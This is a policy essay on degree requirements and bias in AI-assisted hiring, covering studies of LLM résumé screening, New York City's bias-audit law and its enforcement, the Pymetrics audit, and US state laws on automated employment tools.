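Many employers have since removed degree requirements from some of their jobs. In a survey of 2,000 US employers reported by Sánchez (2026) in *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*, 23 percent had done so within three years and another 20 percent were in the process. Yet the share of US jobs requiring at least a bachelor's degree rose from 16.6 percent in November 2023 to 19.3 percent in November 2025, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Where Do College Degrees Still Matter in a “Skills-First” Job Market?* (2026). A change in the mix of jobs on offer could explain part of the rise.

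Dropping degree requirements has changed hiring much less than the announcements suggest. The Burning Glass Institute's *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024) found that in jobs that dropped the requirement, the share of hires without degrees rose by 3.5 percentage points. Because few jobs had dropped it, the increase came to about 97,000 people a year out of 77 million hires, or roughly 1 in 800. Nearly all of the increase came from 37 percent of the firms that had dropped requirements.

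Newer research by the same institute, which Sánchez summarises, covers more than 1,000 large employers and finds a rise of only 2 points. This figure counts hires with credentials other than degrees, such as industry certificates, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier one.

The few workers without degrees who get jobs that used to require one seem to benefit. *Are decredentialed jobs a route to upward mobility?* (2025) finds that workers who made this move earned about $6,000 a year more than similar workers for at least five years. They were more likely to be Black, Hispanic or female than the people already in the jobs, which suggests that the old requirements had excluded those groups disproportionately. But most employers in the study kept hiring graduates.

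Some state governments have also committed to removing degree requirements. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in those states, the share of government jobs requiring a degree fell by 2.5 percentage points for each year of the policy. This estimate measures access to jobs and gives little information about who was hired.

Hiring may have changed so little for several reasons. An employer may delete the degree requirement from its advertisement but forget to switch off the filter. It may rank applicants with a model trained on years of decisions that favoured graduates. Its managers may also prefer graduates. In the survey that Sánchez reports, 76 percent of employers preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree even for jobs that didn't require one. These studies don't establish how much each reason matters. Another possible reason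 is that few people without degrees apply. *From Degrees to Skills*, a randomised trial completed in March 2026, was designed to investigate this.

### The name of the college

A degree filter checks only the level of education, so it treats a Harvard graduate and a University of Central Arkansas graduate alike. A recruiter or a model may also consider the college's prestige, which affects people who have already passed the filter. The candidates from non-elite colleges who gained from Cowgill's algorithm were among them.

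Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a college's prestige, but not of the applicant's level of education, in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. They took 400 real pairs of résumés and job descriptions, ten for each of 40 occupations, and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known ones. Twelve language models, all from 2024 or earlier, then rated each match from 1 to 10.

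The researchers counted an occupation as biased if the college still helped predict the rating after a statistical procedure had removed weak predictors. By this measure, gender and racial bias had largely disappeared from the newest models, but education bias had not. It affected 20 percent of occupations in Llama 3, 40 percent in its successor, Llama 3.1, and almost none in GPT-4o.

These percentages show how often the college changed a model's rating, but most of the changes were tiny. The next table gives the average change in rating compared with an Ivy League degree, with ranges across groups of occupations.

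| Model | Women's college | Historically Black college |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | +0.06 to +0.22 | +0.09 to +0.46 |
| Llama 3 | −0.02 to 0 | 0 to +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.03 to 0 | 0 to +0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.02 to −0.01 | −0.01 to 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 to +0.01 | 0 |

A shift of 0.03 on a ten-point scale would rarely matter except between applicants who were otherwise tied. The true effects could be somewhat larger, because the procedure shrinks estimates towards zero and the averages may combine occupations with opposite effects. But the table gives little support to Iso and colleagues' conclusion that educational bias in recent models remains significant, if "significant" means large.

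The table also leaves out the lesser-known colleges, which offer the clearest test of prestige, and the paper gives no such averages for them. The name of a women's college or a historically Black college suggests the applicant's sex or race, so a model's reaction to it may have little to do with education. The researchers also told the models to consider educational background, so some reaction was to be expected.

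*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) notes that firms including McKinsey and Goldman Sachs have been known to screen candidates, even those with advanced degrees, on their scores in the SAT, a US college admissions test. In 2015 the average SAT reading score was 433 for students whose families earned under $20,000 and 570 for those whose families earned over $200,000. An employer that uses these scores is relying on a selection that took place in secondary school.

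### When preferring more education is accurate

A model that ranks a graduate above a non-graduate may be right. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models choose the better-qualified applicant. They listed the qualifications in real job advertisements and had language models write pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more from the list. Nine models then chose an applicant from each pair or declared a tie.

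The models picked the better-qualified applicant an average of 85 percent of the time when the résumés differed in education and 81 percent when they differed in soft skills such as curiosity. Most errors across the study were ties, so the models rarely picked the less-qualified applicant.

In one of these pairs, the employer advertised for someone with a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models rated the two as tied, which Castleman and colleagues counted as a mistake. But if the second applicant had enough experience, a tie was the correct answer under the employer's rule.

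A bigger problem is that the study treats a qualification as relevant because the employer listed it. Duke Power listed a high school diploma, so a tool that enforced its rule would have scored perfectly. The test can show whether a model follows an employer's requirements, but not whether those requirements predict good work. Castleman and colleagues describe a good score as necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity.

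To find out whether a degree deserves any weight, an employer has to compare people who are alike in everything else it knows about them:

value of a degree = P(success | degree, other features) − P(success | no degree, same features).

Preferring graduates excludes people for no benefit if the result is close to zero, but some preference is accurate if the result is clearly positive. US licensing rules require graduate training for nurse practitioners, one of the jobs that Castleman and colleagues tested, so an employer can't accept experience alone as a substitute.

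Holding everything else equal is as hard for education as for age, because deleting a four-year degree from a résumé leaves four years to fill. It is often more realistic to compare a degree with four extra years in the job.

### A degree that predicts selection but not performance

Suppose 500 graduates and 500 non-graduates apply for the insurer's claims jobs, and 60 percent of each group would do the job well. The recruiters prefer graduates but otherwise can't tell strong applicants from weak ones.

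| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters hire | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Do the job well | 120 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Score from a model trained on recruiters' decisions | 40% | 10% |
| Score from a model trained on job performance | 60% | 60% |

The insurer uses the decision-trained model to pick 250 people from another 1,000 similar applicants. All 250 will be graduates, and about 150 of them will do the job well, roughly the same number as if the insurer had picked 250 applicants at random. The model also excludes all 300 non-graduates who would have done well. Even the biased recruiters hired 50 non-graduates, but the model picks none because it takes only the highest-ranked applicants.

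The performance figures are a fair guide only because the recruiters chose blindly within each group. If they had demanded more of non-graduates, bias reversal could have hidden a real advantage for graduates among all applicants. This objection applies less to Duke Power's records, because the company hired its older white employees before it required diplomas. However, some poor performers may have left before anyone made the comparison.

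A degree can predict performance and still be a poor filter. If 70 percent of 500 graduates and 60 percent of 500 non-graduates would do well in a job, a small bonus for a degree is accurate. But rejecting everyone without a degree keeps 350 good applicants and excludes 300.

### Older people without degrees

Older people are less likely to have degrees, because fewer people went to university when they were young. Suppose 200 people in their thirties and 200 people over 55 apply to the insurer, and 45 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group have degrees. A degree filter passes 90 younger people and 60 older ones, so the older group's pass rate is 0.67 times the younger group's, even though the filter doesn't use anyone's age. The real gap varies by country and occupation, and it may be small between people in their forties and people in their fifties.

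Experience often makes up for a missing degree, but a filter may not count it. The 52-year-old applicant described at the start has twelve years of claims work, and a degree filter would reject her before the software gave her any points for it.

Fuller and colleagues describe employers adding a four-year degree to the requirements for jobs that people without degrees were already doing. Someone without a degree who has done such a job for 20 years can usually keep it, as Duke Power's white employees did, but if she loses it, she may not qualify for the same job elsewhere.

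An older applicant without a degree may have a weaker legal case than the workers who sued Duke Power. An older Black applicant could challenge a degree rule for its effect by race, as they did, but an older white man would probably have to rely on the federal age law, which doesn't let applicants challenge a rule for its effect by age in the states where *Kleber* and *Villarreal* apply.

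## Bias audits: New York City's law and outside checks

An older applicant who suspects that a degree filter or a low score kept her from getting a job can rarely compare her result with other people's, because only the employer or its vendor has the figures. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to publish some of them. It forbids employers to screen applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit in the past year and the employer has posted a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers can comply without testing their tools for bias by age, pregnancy or education.

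### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, category or recommendation, if that result "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially" narrowly, as relying on the result alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

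Suppose the insurer combines a tool's score with a recruiter's rating and a written test. The tool needs an audit if its score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, but not if all three count equally. Even then, a low score from the tool could keep an applicant from getting an interview.

The rules also apply only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. A screening rule that a person wrote, such as a degree filter or the age limits iTutorGroup allegedly used, therefore appears to need no audit, even if it excludes many people.

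Software that looks for candidates is exempt too. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position. An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to search a résumé bank or invite applications. Workday's Fetch, which suggests past applicants for new vacancies, would probably be exempt.

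### Who does the audit and what employers publish

An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor can arrange one audit for all its customers, but each employer is still responsible for making sure one has been done. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on other companies' data only if it has also given the auditor its own.

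The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also say how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes a right to opt out, but the rules only require employers to explain how to request an alternative process, not to provide one.

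An employer that uses a tool without an audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so penalties for a 30-day month could reach $44,000. An employer that publishes very poor audit results faces no penalty under this law and can keep using the tool, though it must still obey ordinary discrimination laws.

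### Selection rates and scoring rates

If a tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (about 48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (about 47 percent), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98.

If a tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 50 of 92 men (54.3 percent) and 34 of 76 women (44.7 percent) score above the median, so the ratio for women compared with men is 0.82. White applicants in the same example have a ratio of 0.58 compared with Hispanic applicants, and an employer could publish that figure and comply fully with the law.

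The scoring rate may not reflect a disparity among the highest scores, which matter most when an employer interviews few people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, but if the insurer interviews only the top 20, it will interview no women.

### No required test for the three groups

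The auditor must compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men. The city took these categories from a form that large employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. The form doesn't cover age, pregnancy or education.

These are minimum requirements. An auditor can test for more, but an employer has little reason to pay for an extra test whose result could help someone sue it. If a trained model scored every applicant over 55 at zero, the insurer could still publish a compliant audit with good ratios for sex and race.

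### People whom recruiters rejected before the tool

An audit can also miss people who never reached the tool. In the earlier example, recruiters let through 750 of 1,000 younger applicants and 250 of 1,000 equally able older ones. Suppose a screening tool then passes half of each remaining group.

| Stage | Younger people passed | Older people passed | Impact ratio for older people |
|---|---|---|---|
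| Recruiters | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 0.33 |
| Screening tool | 375 of 750 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 375 of 1,000 (37.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) | 0.33 |

The ratio for the whole process is the recruiters' ratio multiplied by the tool's. The tool's ratio, 1.00, shows that it added no further gap in pass rates, which is what someone deciding whether to replace the software needs to know. An older person wondering whether she has a fair chance at this company needs the ratio for the whole process, 0.33. The recruiters' ratio, also 0.33, shows that the disparity arose in their screening.

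New York's rules don't make clear which ratio an auditor should publish. They define the selection rate as the number of people who move forward divided by the number who applied, and the applicants could include everyone the recruiters rejected. But the rules also require the auditor to use data collected while the employer was using the tool to assess candidates. Those data will usually leave out people recruiters had already rejected, so an auditor who receives only the tool's records will calculate a ratio of 1.00.

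The tool can do little to repair the disparity. To reach a ratio of 0.8 for the whole process while passing 375 younger people, it would have to pass 300 older people, and only 250 are left. Even if it passed all 250, the ratio would be 0.67.

The tool's ratio of 1.00 also does not show that it treats older people fairly. The 250 older applicants who reached it were all strong, whereas the 750 younger ones included 250 weak applicants. If the tool passes only strong people, it passes 375 of the 500 strong younger applicants (75 percent) but only 125 of the 250 strong older ones (50 percent). The tool is then harder on strong older applicants, but the overall pass rates are equal because recruiters had already removed the weak older ones. An auditor could detect the problem only with a measure of ability other than the tool's own score.

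### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance*, student investigators working with Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers in the law's first year. They found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools didn't "substantially" assist anyone. Because employers make that judgment themselves and don't have to publish it, an outsider can't tell a company that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

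### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

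One reason may be that complaints didn't get through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75 percent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Even a working hotline might have received few complaints, because applicants rarely know that software scored them or whether an audit exists.

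The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The department hadn't used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

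These numbers don't measure how many employers break the law. The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review didn't cover employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. The first two refusals matter most because applicants can't complain about a tool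 they don't know about.

Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission who took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Most of the priorities it describes, however, are consumer issues such as hidden fees and subscriptions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

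New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office that has an online complaint portal and could recommend enforcement action to other agencies. Neither measure changes which groups a bias audit must compare.

### Pymetrics and the problem with averages

New York City lets an auditor combine results from several employers and different types of job. A study by Bommasani and colleagues of algorithms from one vendor, Pymetrics, shows how much combining results can hide. The data cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

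Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games, which Pymetrics used to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and processing speed. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, these models recommended 58 percent of applicants, and employers were likely to reject the rest without looking further.

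The training label was therefore whether a person currently worked at the company. Every employee had passed the company's earlier human screening, while the comparison group was made up of people whose ability to do the job was unknown. A model trained this way can inherit bias from earlier hiring, including any bias against older people. Pymetrics tried to limit such effects by adjusting its models before release, and an earlier study, funded by Pymetrics, found that it had done so for seven of them.

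When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the positions, the models seemed to meet the four-fifths rule. They recommended 58.3 percent of white, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.90.

The results for individual positions were worse. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6 percent) had an adverse impact on them. The figure was 47 of 883 (5.3 percent) for Asian applicants and below 1 percent for white applicants. Some positions attracted many more people than others, so 31 percent of Black applicants had applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on Black people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 from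 Asian people would have gone forward.

An average across jobs can hide a large disparity in one of them. Suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. In nine of the jobs, its tool passes 60 people from each group. In the tenth, it passes 60 white applicants and 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.33. Across all ten jobs, it passes 600 white applicants and 560 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.93.

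When hundreds of positions are tested separately, some will show large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used a statistical correction for this. Without it, they would have found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6 percent of positions.

About 60 percent of applicants hadn't reported their race. The researchers expect the true number of affected positions to be higher, because they had to leave out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The rates could be too high or too low if applicants who withheld their race performed differently in the games from those who reported it.

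### People rejected for every job

An impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals are rejected everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because each applicant had the same identification number at every employer. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10 percent for all four. If every decision had been independent and every position had rejected the average 42 percent, about 3 percent would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent for all ten, though only about 500 people applied for exactly ten.

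Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If an applicant played badly because she was tired, every employer she applied to through Pymetrics in that period used the same results. Some employers also shared a model, so someone who applied to two of them received the same score from both.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. Those companies used a mix of people and software, and the software probably came from different vendors.

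The researchers then had Pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52, but might never apply for the jobs those models screen for. In a simulation where people applied for a wider but still realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent. They would have needed ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

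Repeated rejection can be justified. If ten accurate tests measured the same essential skill, an applicant without it should fail all ten. The study has no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so it can't show which rejections were justified.

The study also can't show how older, pregnant or less-educated applicants fared, because the only personal characteristics in its data are gender, race and country. Age data would have been especially useful because processing speed, one of the traits the games measured, tends to decline with age. The study found few problems by gender, with an adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

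Outside researchers rarely get data like these. Pymetrics could ask Bommasani and colleagues to remove confidential information before publication but couldn't veto their findings. The researchers worry that their results may discourage other vendors from cooperating, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

### Audits by the UK's data protection regulator

In November 2024 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published the results of voluntary audits of companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It looked mainly at how the companies collected and used personal information, whereas an auditor in New York can comply with the city's law by calculating selection rates.

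Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A New York audit might not cover such a filter, because a person sets it. Other tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names, often without their knowledge. The regulator warned that such guesses are not accurate enough for monitoring bias. New York also forbids auditors to use inferred characteristics.

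The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Its published findings describe practices that could exclude people, but they don't name the companies, give selection rates for older, pregnant or less-educated applicants, or show how many people those practices excluded.

### What an audit of the three groups would need

To audit for age, an employer would need to collect applicants' ages without showing them to recruiters or the software. It could ask for an age band on a separate, voluntary form that only the auditor can open. Federal regulations don't prohibit employers from asking applicants their age, but they state that agencies will scrutinize such questions, and state rules may be stricter. Estimating ages from graduation dates is a poor substitute, as the Workday plaintiffs' résumés show.

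The audit would also need enough people. Suppose a tool's true pass rates are 30 percent for younger applicants and 24 percent for older ones, an impact ratio of 0.8. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the auditor would need about 850 people in each age group. If only 40 percent gave their age, roughly the share of Pymetrics applicants who gave their race, the job would have to attract more than 2,100 people from each group, which few single jobs do. An auditor could combine similar jobs within one company, but should also publish the results for each job with enough applicants to analyse separately.

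Employers rarely record pregnancy, so an audit for pregnancy bias would have to use paired résumé tests like those described earlier. New York already allows artificial test data when an employer lacks enough real data for a meaningful audit, and the department sets no requirements for how auditors create that data. The tests should cover the application form as well as the model, since a pregnant woman's answer to a question about start dates can rule her out before the model scores her.

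Education is easier to audit because applicants state it, but an audit limited to the trained model may miss people who were rejected earlier. Suppose 400 people apply to the insurer and a degree filter rejects 240 of them. An auditor who receives only the model's records will see 160 graduates and no applicants without degrees to compare them with.

For all three groups, the employer would have to keep the files of applicants rejected before the tool scored them, and record the stage at which each was rejected and whether a recruiter, an outside agency or a fixed rule made the decision. An auditor could then calculate a ratio for every stage at which the group's members are known. With the complete files, the auditor could also run the tool on these applicants, much as the researchers reran Pymetrics' models. In the example of 2,000 applicants, that would show whether the tool would have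 passed any of the 750 older people whom recruiters rejected, but not how well they would have done the job.

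## Laws in the United States and the European Union

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires employers to do an audit as thorough as the one just described. Discrimination laws cover rejections by recruiters as well as by software, but rejected applicants usually have to find the evidence themselves. Newer AI laws require employers to tell applicants about their software, and the EU's will also require developers to check it for bias. Most of these duties apply only when an employer uses the software, so they do little for applicants a recruiter has already rejected.

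### Executive Order 14281 and the EEOC

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact cases a lower priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The administration must also review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on this theory of liability.

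The EEOC then told staff in an internal memo to close, by September 30, 2025, all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers would get "right to sue" letters by the end of October and then have 90 days to go to federal court. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, and calls both roles critical to cases about hiring software.

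Evidence is harder for an applicant to get without an EEOC investigation. When the EEOC investigates a charge, it can demand an employer's records on everyone who applied, before any lawsuit begins. An applicant acting alone generally has to sue, and often defeat a motion to dismiss, before she can obtain those records.

Leah Cross, a worker who alleged that Amazon's delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom, has challenged the closures in court. She said the quotas affected women more than men. The EEOC interviewed her in January 2025 and dismissed her charge that September. According to National Law Review, she argues in her lawsuit against the agency that it broke its statutory duties and made a new rule without enough commissioners.

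In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual form on which companies with at least 100 employees report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff. The agency argued that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that the form's burden outweighs its benefit, according to Greene (2026), *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Ending the form would remove little information about older, pregnant and less-educated applicants, because the form doesn't record age, pregnancy or education and covers employees rather than applicants.

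### Why private lawsuits remain possible

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and neither can the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Applicants can still sue, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency. That is a short time for an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her. A person with an age claim can sue 60 days after filing the charge, without waiting for a right-to-sue letter.

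After an employer justifies its practice in a Title VII case, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Suppose the insurer proves that its degree rule helps it find good claims handlers. A Black applicant could answer that accepting five years of claims work instead of a degree would find equally good handlers and exclude fewer Black people. The federal age law has no equivalent step, which is another reason age claims are harder to win.

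The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would also make Title VII claims harder. An employer could defend a practice by showing only that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove, from the first complaint onwards, that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. An employer that uses both software and recruiters could then blame the disparity on whichever one the applicant had not challenged.

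In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that managers' discretionary judgments can have an unlawful disparate impact, just as tests can. Under Title VII, a court may also treat the whole hiring process as one practice if an applicant can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. Federal law therefore covers human rejections made before the automated tool was used. An employer that keeps no record of who rejected each applicant may have to defend the entire process.

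An employer also cannot excuse a biased stage by showing that the final results were balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with about 80 percent of white candidates. The state agency then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it. The same rule would apply to the insurer described earlier, whose tool favoured men but whose managers then hired men and women at equal rates.

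### The constitutional objection

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its results until the numbers look equal. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination.

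*Ricci* can also support the opposite conclusion. The Court found New Haven liable because it lacked strong evidence that using the exam would have been unlawful, so the law already punishes employers who discard results just to balance the numbers. Employers are safer checking whether their requirements predict good work. Civil rights groups object to the administration's remedy as well as its reasoning. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights complains that the order presses agencies to seek to end court orders that earlier plaintiffs won.

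The constitutional argument is much weaker for age. Courts examine government classifications by race very strictly, but they uphold those by age if they have any rational reason. Pressure to hire more older people would therefore raise little constitutional difficulty. The opinion also concerns Title VII, which doesn't cover age, but the executive order doesn't distinguish between race and age.

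### Illinois and California

House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to forbid employers to use AI in recruitment or hiring if it "has the effect" of discriminating against a protected class. Applicants don't have to prove intent. The Act covers pregnancy and age from 40, but not education. Since 2025 it has also covered family responsibilities, which may help a mother whose résumé shows a gap for childcare. The bill separately bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, but it doesn't mention graduation years.

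The bill forbids discrimination against "employees" and requires notice to "an employee", but it lists recruitment and hiring among the uses it covers, so excluding applicants would make little sense. It counts a system as AI only if the system infers its outputs from its inputs. A degree filter that a manager wrote probably falls outside that definition, though the rest of the Human Rights Act would still apply. The bill does not require testing. An applicant can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later go to court.

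California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover any "computational process" that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, which is broad enough to include a simple filter. An employer may not use such a system, or a proxy closely correlated with a protected characteristic, to discriminate. Protected characteristics include pregnancy and being 40 or older. California's statute states that disparate-impact claims are available for age, so older applicants have a clearer legal basis for these claims there than under federal law, which is disputed.

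The regulations give employers a reason to test their tools, though they don't require it. Anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it might be worse off than one that never tested, which could discourage some from testing.

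California requires employers to keep applications and data from automated systems for four years, including applications that recruiters rejected before the tool processed them. The same civil rights law covers human and automated decisions, so an applicant can challenge both.

The regulations treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, whether or not the company uses software. Vendors may therefore face claims alongside their customers. Workday already has to defend itself against California claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

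### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's original AI act, which never took effect, would have gone further than either by requiring employers and developers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it.

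Suppose the 52-year-old applicant without a degree lives in Colorado and applies to the insurer in February 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the insurer to tell her that it uses automated technology to help decide, which it can do with a prominent notice near the application form. If the technology contributes to her rejection, the insurer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used.

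She can also ask the insurer to correct false information, such as twelve years of experience that the software misread as two, and to have a person reconsider the decision. She can't demand a correction of the score itself, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the software's output. Most human review doesn't meet this standard. But employers must offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an insurer with 350 rejected applicants for one job may argue that it can't review them all.

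The law covers technology that uses computation to produce a score, ranking or classification, even if it does not learn from data. A degree filter or an age cutoff would therefore count if it affected the outcome. The 30 days run from a decision, but if the insurer ranks the applicant 140th and nobody opens her file, it may not be clear when, or whether, anyone decided to reject her. The attorney general can clarify such points in rules.

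Developers must tell employers which categories of data they used to train the tool, as far as they know, and describe the tool's known limitations and risks. That could alert an employer that a model had learned from recruiters' decisions. But neither developers nor employers have to test for bias, and applicants have no right to see what the developer disclosed about training. An applicant whom a recruiter rejected before the tool ran gets no explanation or review under this law, because no software influenced the decision.

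Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Applicants can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's older law. The court then divides fault between the employer and the developer, and a contract clause can't shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. Some vendors have insisted on such clauses.

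### Connecticut's notices

Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) separates its rules on notices from its rules on discrimination, and the two sets take effect a year apart.

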